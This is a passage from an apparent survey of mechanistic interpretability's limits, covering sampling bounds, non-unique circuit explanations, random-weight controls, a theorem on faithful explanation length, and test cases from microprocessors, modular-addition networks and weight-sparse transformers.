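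The same formula gives an upper bound on how often a mechanism acts when researchers look for it and find no cases. If a mechanism acted on 1% of prompts, the chance of missing it in 300 random prompts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So if none of the 300 prompts show it, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about 1%. For *n* prompts, the bound is about 3/*n*. This is called the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers use it when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect.

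The bound assumes that the prompts are independent and drawn at random from those people will really use. Interpretability studies rarely meet these assumptions. Most published case studies use prompts that the researchers picked, so the bound doesn't apply to them. Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 prompts from only 30 combinations of wording and name order, so for predicting what happens with other wordings, they are closer to 30 samples than to 3,000.

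The other assumption is that the detector never misses. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a tool detects a mechanism in only a fraction *d* of the cases where it acts, the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*). With *d* = 0.25, finding nothing in 300 prompts is consistent with a mechanism that acts on up to 4% of prompts. If researchers don't know *d*, or if the tool always misses the mechanism, they have no bound.

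Researchers can sometimes do better than counting cases when they study rare behaviours rather than mechanisms. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, which gives a number for every query even if the behaviour never appears in a sampled answer. The paper extrapolates from how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries to deployments too large to test. This still requires past queries to be representative of future ones, which the paper describes as a hope.

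### How many interactions there are to check

Even if a sample includes every feature, it may not include the combinations that matter. The number of pairs among *m* features is

pairs = *m* × (*m* − 1) / 2

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, which form about 450 trillion possible pairs. About 235 features are active at a token, and they form about 27,500 pairs. Researchers would therefore need at least 16 billion tokens to see every pair active together once, even if no pair occurred twice. Seeing every triple would take far more tokens, because one token shows only about 2.1 million of the 4.5 × 10^21 possible triples.

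These totals are upper limits on the work, because most pairs may not matter. Many features never occur together, and others occur together without affecting each other. If the effects of two features simply add, researchers can study each feature alone and predict their combined effect. If all effects add, 30 million measurements, one per feature, would be enough to predict the effects of all 450 trillion pairs.

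Modular structure would also help. If the features fell into 30,000 groups of 1,000 and interacted only within their group, about 15 billion pairs would remain, or one in 30,000. If each feature interacted with just 100 others, wherever they were, 1.5 billion pairs would remain.

Attribution graphs suggest that real interactions are sparse on any one prompt, since Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about one edge in 500. But different edges may matter on different prompts, so a model could still use a very large number of interactions overall. Even when interactions are sparse, researchers have to find the important pairs, and a pair that matters only in rare contexts is as hard to find as any other rare mechanism.

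### Many explanations that fit equally well

A larger sample helps only if the data can distinguish between the possible explanations. If we can measure only the sum *x* + *y*, we can't work out *x*, however precise the measurement is. Statisticians say that *x* is not identifiable from such data.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. They trained networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test them. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise.

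XOR is useful here because different algorithms compute it. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then combines the answers:

(*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*)

Another looks for each of the two acceptable cases:

(*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*)

Both give the right output for every input, but they take different intermediate steps. An explanation of the network should establish which steps it takes and which neurons carry them out.

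Researchers usually look for such an explanation in one of two ways. Some first find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then interpret its parts. Others start with an algorithm and search the network for places that might hold its intermediate values. Méloux and colleagues applied the usual criteria for both methods and accepted only perfect scores.

| What they looked for | Criterion | How many passed |
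|---|---|---|
| Circuits | The circuit alone gets every answer right | 85 |
| Interpretations of those circuits as logic gates | The gates' values match the neurons' activations at every step | 45,543, or about 536 per circuit |
| Places where a chosen algorithm could be | Copying activations between runs changes the output just as copying the algorithm's values would | 159, for two algorithms |

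The criterion for the 159 placements is the strictest, because it covers interventions as well as ordinary runs. Both algorithms still passed, each in more than one place. They were the only two the researchers tried of the 56 algorithms their search had found.

This count exaggerates the disagreement somewhat, because the 85 circuits draw on only six hidden neurons and must share many parts. But Méloux and colleagues count most of the explanations as incompatible, meaning that they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Choosing by simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

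As the researchers increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. These counts are, if anything, too low, because the search skipped the largest circuits.

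By contrast, when the researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute more logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they went from one function to four, then levelled off. This is possibly because a network that computes more functions has fewer unused parts. A language model learns far more tasks than these networks but also has far more parts, so we can't predict from these experiments how ambiguous its explanations will be.

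Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 circuits that worked equally well. They accept that toy networks differ greatly from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the ambiguity to disappear at larger scales should show why.

### Limits on how to translate activations

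The number of explanations also depends on how freely researchers may translate activations into an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the translation is unrestricted, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm, under assumptions they consider reasonable. Roughly, a flexible enough translation can perform the algorithm's computation itself, so researchers can learn nothing about the network from a perfect match.

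Most researchers avoid this by allowing only linear translations, which read each variable from a direction in the activations. The restriction makes a match more meaningful, but it is right only if models store information that way. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. So the restriction is reasonable for language models, but the support for it is empirical rather than a proof. Without the restriction, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a translation may be.

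### Whether an explanation has to be unique

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues discuss this view and cite a dispute in interpretability as an example. In 2023, Makelov and others warned that some interventions can activate dormant pathways and misrepresent how a model works. Defenders of one such method answered that its explanations still served their goal of predicting and controlling the model.

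The reply works well for the XOR network because researchers can test all four of its basic inputs, so whichever explanation they choose will predict the right output. It works less well for a language model, where two explanations can agree on every tested prompt and still make different predictions about the next one, and the tested prompts can't show which prediction to trust.

Uniqueness also matters when changing the model. If two explanations locate the same algorithm in different neurons, an engineer who edits the neurons named by one may not change the behaviour.

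### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Some explanations fail a more basic test, because the same method also produces them for a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 1,000 tests of unrelated data will give about 50 false positives.

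The equivalent in AI is to run an interpretability method on a network with random weights. In one experiment, researchers averaged the activations in each layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to use these averages to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. For every layer, the probe did much better than guessing, but it did not do significantly better than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

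A probe can perform well on random layers because they scramble their input without destroying it. The activations still depend on which words were in the review, and the probe can learn during its own training that some words are more common in bad reviews. Its success shows that the information is present, but not that the network computed the review's sentiment.

A random control can also support a finding. The researchers trained probes on Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone, before the first layer, accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. When the embeddings passed through layers with random weights, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did better than the random ones, by a wide statistical margin in the last layers, so the trained layers add some geographical structure of their own. If the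 researchers had compared the trained layers only with guessing, they would have credited the layers with knowledge that was already in the embeddings.

The same problem affects features. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that automatic interpretability scores for features do not distinguish a trained network from a random one. A feature with a clear label is therefore weak evidence of a learned mechanism. Experiments that change a feature and predict the effect, as in the Dallas case, provide stronger evidence, though they would also benefit from a random control. For attribution graphs, this control would take a lot of compute because each randomised network would need its own transcoder.

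### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and test it against alternatives. For a random control, they would score the explanation of the real network, score the explanations that the same method gives for randomised ones, and calculate

p-value = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as well) / (1 + number of randomised networks)

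With 20 randomised networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Researchers can also randomise only a few layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained copy of the model. Each control tests a different alternative explanation, and several require no more than one extra forward pass.

Passing such a test is only a minimum. To find out whether the evidence singles out one explanation, researchers also have to state which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will allow, and how they measure errors. The best explanation has the lowest average error over those questions. If several incompatible explanations tie, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

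A small example shows how much depends on the questions. A network copies its input *X*, which is 0 or 1, into two parts, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. Researchers consider four possible circuits, setting everything outside each one to 0.

| Circuit | Ordinary runs | *A* forced to 1 while *X* = 0 | *B* forced to 1 while *X* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part | Wrong when *X* = 1 | Wrong | Wrong |
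| *A* only | Right | Right | Wrong |
| *B* only | Right | Wrong | Right |
| *A* and *B* | Right | Right | Right |

On ordinary runs, three circuits explain the model's behavior perfectly, namely *A* alone, *B* alone and the two together. A preference for the smallest circuit leaves *A* and *B* tied, and no general preference can break the tie because the two parts are interchangeable. If researchers also force each part to 1 in turn, only the circuit with both parts still explains every result. Adding tests can never increase the number of perfect explanations, so more varied interventions are a good way to reduce ambiguity. In a large network, however, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, particularly if a backup pathway works only in certain contexts.

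The paper also distinguishes a measurement from the claim researchers base on it. Wang and colleagues measured a 5% drop after removing the name movers, but this doesn't show that those heads hardly matter, because backup heads had taken over.

Researchers who state their questions in advance can still pick ones that favour the explanation they already prefer. The paper acknowledges this and asks only that they declare their choices so that others can judge them. It also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. That exemption could reasonably cover many of the published case studies, but someone would still have to test the hypotheses they generate.

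### A theorem about completely faithful explanations

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that even with better data, an AI that performs a complex task well can't have an explanation that is both completely faithful and short enough to understand.

They treat an AI as a program that assigns a probability to every possible output for a given input. The theorem relates three quantities, which we can measure in bits:

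- **Surprise** is −log₂ of the probability that the AI gives to the correct output. An output with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, and a better AI has less surprise on average.
- **Explanation length** is the length of a completely faithful explanation. Suzuki and Wang call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the AI's probabilities to any desired precision.
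- **Complexity** is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. Mathematicians call this Kolmogorov complexity.

For every AI, input and output,

surprise + explanation length + 2 log₂(explanation length + 1) ≥ complexity + constant

The constant is the same for all of them, and the inequality also holds on average over any set of tasks. If complexity is high and surprise is low, the explanation has to be long.

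The proof uses the explanation to compress the output. A completely faithful explanation provides the AI's probabilities, and a standard technique called Shannon–Fano–Elias coding uses them to give likely outputs short codes. The code for an output is a few bits longer than the output's surprise. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoding program together form a program that produces the exact output, so their combined length can't be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithmic term accounts for the bits that mark where the explanation ends.

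Suppose the shortest program for a correct answer is 10,000 bits long, and the AI's surprisal for that answer is 1,000 bits. If we ignore the constant and the logarithmic term, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 9,000 bits, or about 1,300 characters of plain English text.

Complexity that comes from chance doesn't lengthen the explanation. If an AI outputs 1,000 random binary digits, each output is complex, but the AI's surprise is just as high, and "choose each digit at random" is a complete explanation. If the AI instead always outputs one particular random-looking string, its surprise is zero and the explanation must contain the string. Suzuki and Wang use an example like this to show that their bound can be arbitrarily stronger than one based on ordinary uncertainty.

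### What the theorem rules out for real models

The inequality holds for language models, but nobody can calculate the minimum length it sets for their explanations, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that tasks such as writing text are probably complex, because programs did them badly until very large models arrived.

For a single prompt, the bound can be small. A program can always produce an answer by printing it, so the answer's complexity can exceed its length only by a constant. The minimum length the theorem sets for an explanation of one short reply therefore can't be much longer than the reply itself. Explaining the whole model is harder, because the same explanation has to work for every prompt. If a model reliably states a million unrelated facts, a completely faithful explanation has to contain them all in some form.

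Suzuki and Wang assume that nobody can understand a very long explanation, whatever it contains. They point out that a model's own weights are a completely faithful but useless explanation. A heavily compressed model with seven billion parameters takes up 28 billion bits, and a person reading day and night reads about four billion bits a year. A long explanation that repeated itself would be readable, but it would have a short equivalent, and the theorem rules out such short explanations when the other conditions hold.

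Their assumption is less convincing for a long but well-organised explanation. Nobody can memorise an encyclopaedia, but people can understand how it works and look up any article. If most of a model's complexity lay in stored facts, its explanation might be an enormous table of those facts and a short account of how the model retrieves and combines them. The theorem doesn't distinguish such an explanation from 28 billion bits of unlabelled numbers.

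The theorem also applies only to completely faithful explanations, which give every probability exactly. An explanation that predicts nearly everything a model does could be much shorter, and Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work. They conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations will always be incomplete. The theorem supports this advice if regulators want explanations that are both short and exact, but it gives no reason to think that a useful approximation is impossible.

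### Worst cases and the models people train

Impossibility results often concern the hardest possible case, and trained models may be easier. An example of a hard case is two language models that behave identically except on one sequence of ten tokens. Random testing would almost certainly never find that sequence among the roughly 10^47 possible ones. Until it did, the observed outputs of both models would be the same, so no statistical method could tell them apart.

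Researchers with access to the model's internals can also inspect the weights for parts that never become active, or search for inputs that activate a suspicious part. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* notes that one can also look for rare behaviours by optimising queries to produce them. A successful search proves that a behaviour exists, but doesn't show how often it occurs in normal use. A poor search can also miss a behaviour that the model has.

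Méloux and colleagues cite work by Federico Adolfi and others on how hard it is to compute answers to questions about circuits, and suggest that interpretability may have fundamental limits. Such results usually concern what an algorithm would need to succeed on every possible network. Training produces only some of those networks, and it may favour ones whose sparse or modular structure makes these questions much easier to answer.

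Some of the large numbers therefore make a study expensive but not impossible. Sixteen billion tokens is far more than anyone could study by hand, but AI companies process much more text than that when they train a model. Software could record which features occur together across that many tokens, although researchers would still have to run interventions to learn which pairs matter.

If two explanations predict the same result for every planned experiment, researchers can't tell them apart by using more computing power. They need a different experiment or a justified assumption about how the network works. They can check such assumptions most thoroughly in small trained models. Some of these models are simple enough that researchers can prove how they behave on every possible input.

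## Tests on systems whose workings are already known

Researchers can test their methods for explaining language models on a system that people already understand, or one small enough to study completely, and see whether the methods correctly explain how it works. They usually can't do this with a language model itself, because nobody knows the correct explanation. Failures in such tests tend to be more informative than successes, because a method that can't explain a simple system is unlikely to explain a complicated one, while success may depend on the system being simple.

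### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip used in the Apple I and, with slight changes, in Atari's early games console. Engineers understand this chip at every level. Transistors form logic gates, the gates form circuits such as adders, and the circuits carry out a program's instructions one at a time. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped 3,510 transistors and built a simulator that can run real games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour, and recorded the state of every transistor.

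They also damaged the transistors one at a time, by holding each permanently on, and checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. Damaging any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and damaging any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. Those 186 perform simple operations, such as part of an addition, that are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program in memory, which the experiment did not change.

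The other analyses also found real patterns that said little about how the chip works:

| Analysis | What it found | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | It has only one physical type |
| Comparing activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | Some transistors respond strongly to brightness | The five that the paper shows have no direct role in setting it |
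| Testing whether activity in one region helps predict later activity in another | In Pitfall, the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic, does not influence the other registers | It does influence them |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components match the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they don't explain the computation |

Jonas and Kording already had all the data, so more of it could not have fixed this. They suggest that better hypotheses would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. They also suggest experiments that isolate a single computation, for example by controlling exactly which instructions the chip runs.

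### Why a chip may be a poor guide to a trained network

A small team of engineers designed the 6502, whereas evolution produced brains and training produces language models. Jonas and Kording agree that this is a reason for caution, but argue that most of the differences make the chip easier to study than a brain, since it is deterministic, has one kind of part and allows any experiment. They conclude that the methods' failure on the chip is still evidence against the methods.

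That reply is less convincing for language models. A processor keeps its programs in a separate memory, so its transistors would look much the same whatever game it was built to play. A trained network has no such separation, and its parts can be specific to a subject, like the features for Texas in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Interpretability researchers also already do some of what Jonas and Kording recommend, such as copying activations between two prompts that differ in one word to try to isolate one computation. On the other hand, engineers divide chips into modules so that people can work on them, and training doesn't organize networks for that purpose. The chip is therefore good evidence that complete records and single-part lesions aren't enough, but not that better-targeted experiments on networks will fail.

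### The worm with a complete wiring diagram

The roundworm *C. elegans* is a biological counterpart to the chip. Its usual form has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a wiring diagram of them since the 1980s. Yet Emmons (2024) reports in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour have not been fully described and that the functions of many neurons are still unknown.

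In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in the worm's head while recording how others responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, they measured the strength, timing and direction of the signals, and whether each signal excited or inhibited its target. The results differed from the predictions of models based on the worm's wiring, partly because neurons also signal to each other outside their direct connections. A later simulation based on the wiring, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026), also grouped neurons differently from the measured signals, although the simulated and measured sets of neurons didn't match exactly.

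So the worm's wiring diagram was an incomplete record of how its neurons affect each other. A language model's weights and code are a complete record of its computation. The worm is therefore weaker evidence than the chip for the claim that a complete record can be hard to interpret.

### Small networks that add on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. It has become a standard test because researchers can train a small network on it and then try every input. With a clock of 59 numbers, there are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers to add.

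Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, described the algorithm that small transformers learn for this task. The network places each number on a circle and adds the angles of the two inputs using trigonometric identities. For inputs *a* and *b*, it then gives each possible answer *c* a score of roughly

score(*c*) = cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

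where *p* is the size of the clock and *k* sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are on the circle. The cosine reaches its maximum when *c* is the right answer. The network adds up scores from several circles with different values of *k*, which makes the right answer stand out more clearly. Nanda and colleagues also used this account to explain grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples seems suddenly to learn the general rule. They found that the general mechanism had been growing gradually, and that the network later removed the memorised answers.

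A few months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can learn a different algorithm. They called the original one the Clock. In their alternative, the Pizza, the network averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on. The score becomes

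score(*c*) = |cos(π*k*(*a* − *b*)/*p*)| × cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*p*)

The extra factor makes the method unreliable when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, as is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the two pairs have different sums. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

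The Pizza networks also show why several pathways to one answer can be useful. Each circle fails on different pairs, so the circles can correct each other's errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, the network got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. Someone who traced one sum through one circle would therefore miss much of the reason the network is reliable.

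Both accounts treated the MLP layer as a black box and established what it did only by trying all the inputs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained how the layer works in the Pizza networks. Each neuron contributes something like the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral whose value is the cosine the network needs. The researchers confirmed the pattern in another 150 networks.

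### One algorithm or two

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), argues that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of one strategy, related to a theorem about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the networks, each group of neurons approximately narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share.

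In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues found that, across 703 trained networks, the first-layer neurons of supposed Clock and Pizza networks responded to the inputs in almost the same way. When they grouped the neurons by circle, both types of network arranged the inputs in a disc, as the Pizza algorithm would. They found the same arrangement in two trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, and concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

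The differences that Zhong and colleagues measured in the networks' outputs still need an explanation, and whether the networks use two algorithms depends partly on how much detail the word "algorithm" covers. Researchers could inspect every weight and test every input, yet they still disagreed about the mechanism almost three years after the first detailed account. More hopefully, if apparently different neurons form the same pattern when researchers study them as a group, some of the variety in explanations of larger models may come from studying pieces that are too small. The lookup tables that Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to use for addition could be such pieces.

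### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to grade explanations that doesn't depend on how convincing they sound. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without running it on every input. The grade depends on how much computation the proof takes and how close the accuracy it guarantees is to the true accuracy.

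Researchers trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no neurons, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, giving each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The models averaged 99.92% accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

| Proof | What it uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
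|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Nothing about the mechanism | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The division into separate pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best sub-cubic | The whole account above | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof saves work by checking only inputs with at most three different numbers. For example, it covers the input 50, 20, 7, 31 by checking simpler inputs such as 50, 20, 20, 31 and 50, 7, 7, 31. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 20 and 7 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two alone. The sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. This lets them cover many inputs at once, but they have to assume the worst possible value for anything the explanation leaves out.

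This assumption lowers the guarantee to 70%, even though the explanation sounds complete. Suppose a calculation contains 100 small errors of up to 0.01 each. If they point in random directions, they will typically add up to about 0.1 or less, but a proof must allow for a total of 1 unless it shows that they don't all point the same way. Gross and colleagues found that such errors grow quickly as they pass through the network. Without a special method for limiting them, some proofs guaranteed an accuracy of just 0.0003%. The researchers suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors stay small in practice.

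A low guarantee can therefore mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the network contains a lot of harmless noise. Still, among proofs of the same type, the guarantee was better for networks that matched the simplified description more closely, so it does reflect faithfulness. The measure can also rank competing explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied it to networks trained on a broader class of operations that includes modular addition. Its new explanation allowed shorter proofs and better guarantees than earlier explanations did. For a substantial fraction of the networks, the guarantee came close to the true accuracy.

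The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has since pursued a less strict standard. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes the aim as estimating a network's behaviour from its structure more efficiently than by running it on random inputs. This standard concerns the typical case rather than the worst case, but it is still very difficult to meet. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, including one with 432 parameters that finds the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC would consider merely matching random sampling on that network "a major research breakthrough". In its post about the collection, ARC says the largest network it more or less completely understands has 32 parameters.

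Training, as well as size, can make a network hard to explain. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports estimates that clearly beat random sampling for wide networks with random weights, which can have far more parameters than the 432-parameter network. These networks are untrained, so their many parts tend to average out in predictable ways. Training gave the smaller network the particular structure that makes it hard to explain.

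### Training a language model to have readable circuits

Researchers can train networks that are easier to explain than ordinary ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with language models that read Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

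The researchers tested the result on 20 simple tasks they wrote, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that performed well when everything outside it was fixed at its average value. At the same level of performance, the circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

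The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron detects that a quotation mark has opened, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the type of closing mark. Unlike an attribution graph, this explanation covers the whole task, including what determines where the head attends.

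Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, because two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had used their explanation to predict a failure on inputs they had not yet tried, which is a small example of what complete understanding would require.

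The main drawback of sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Making a model of fixed size sparser also makes it less capable. Larger models offer a better trade-off between capability and readable circuits, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review published a year later, still describes that scale as a challenge.

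### Small circuits that give the wrong explanation

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment on models trained on simple stories. He also found that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but some of those circuits didn't describe what the model was doing.

In one test, a researcher searched for a circuit that would predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, instead of the sensible "he" and "she". The model had no reason to have learned this rule, yet the search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. Predicting "he" and "she" needed about ten nodes, so circuit size helped only a little in distinguishing the real task from the nonsensical one.

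Another test used sentences with two names, in which the right pronoun matched the first name. In the sentences Drori used to find the circuits, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name's gender. He ran the search 100 times with different random starting points. Many of the circuits used this rule and failed almost completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on such sentences, so it can't have been relying on that rule.

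Drori switched parts off by setting them to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may also have made them less faithful. Drori regards his results as a criticism of the search for circuits, not of sparse training. That seems right, because a search that rewards only small size and good performance can assemble a working circuit from parts that play other roles in the full model. The bracket circuit is more credible because predictions based on it held in the full model.

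Further evidence suggests that sparse training itself helps. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, which was not true of the dense models it tested.

### Checking the tools against known parts

Researchers can also use purpose-built models to test the tools for studying ordinary models. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories. Each of its five layers has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at any token. Each layer's output is therefore a sum of eight known directions, the kind of structure that feature-finding tools are supposed to recover.

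The researchers tried two tools on the middle layer. A transcoder found directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to the true ones. A sparse autoencoder, which uses only the layer's output and is trained to rebuild it from a few features, scored 0.47. Both tools had the advantage of being set to the correct total number of features and the correct number of active ones. The transcoder still missed the true directions by a considerable margin, even though it reproduced the layer's output with an error of only 1%. Nobody knows the correct settings for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, so there is little reason to expect the features found in it to be more accurate.

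*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found a more specific fault in the type of transcoder used for Anthropic's attribution graphs. In a toy model that computes logical functions in several known steps, such a transcoder can replace those steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts. The resulting explanation still matches the model's outputs but omits the intermediate steps. This adds to the doubts about the short paths in the Copenhagen example, although a toy model can't show how often this happens in large models.

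### How far the successes carry over

The successful explanations all concern tasks with a clear right answer. For modular addition and finding the largest number, researchers could also list every input. A proof of accuracy requires a precise definition of correct behaviour, which most requests to a language model lack, so better interpretability tools alone would not make these proofs possible for a chatbot.

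Explanations also get harder quickly as the tasks become less simple. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think they could have understood it without knowing the task in advance. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283, and they doubt they could have understood that circuit the same way. They deliberately chose tasks that looked simple, and each circuit still took a researcher about a day. They expect complex behaviour in more capable models to produce extremely large circuits, and they accept that some of this behaviour may have no simple description.

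Knowledge of particular mechanisms could carry over from sparse models to dense ones. The failure on long lists appeared in dense models too, which suggests that sparse and dense models sometimes solve a problem in the same way. Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model together with a dense one, using "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect.

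They suggest building such a sparse partner for a narrow but important part of a large model's behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. Researchers would get hypotheses from the sparse model but would still have to test them in the large one.

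## Surveys of whole networks: neurons, features and weights

Researchers could explain the smallest networks because they could inspect every part and try every input. They can't try every input to a large language model, but they can inspect every part. A survey therefore starts from the network instead of a prompt. It lists the parts, describes what each one does and maps the connections between them. A good enough survey could reveal a mechanism that none of the sampled prompts triggered.

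Surveys of whole networks still rely partly on sampling, because researchers usually work out what a part does by looking at texts that activate it. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a part, which could be one of the model's own neurons, a feature that a second model has extracted, or a piece of the weights.

### Early censuses of neurons

Automated surveys began with image networks. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes one method, Network Dissection, which marks the areas of each image where a unit's activation is in its top 1%. A separate model marks the areas that show a particular concept, such as a dog. The score is the overlap between the two areas, measured by the Jaccard index, which researchers also use to compare circuits. The method can only find concepts that the second model can detect.

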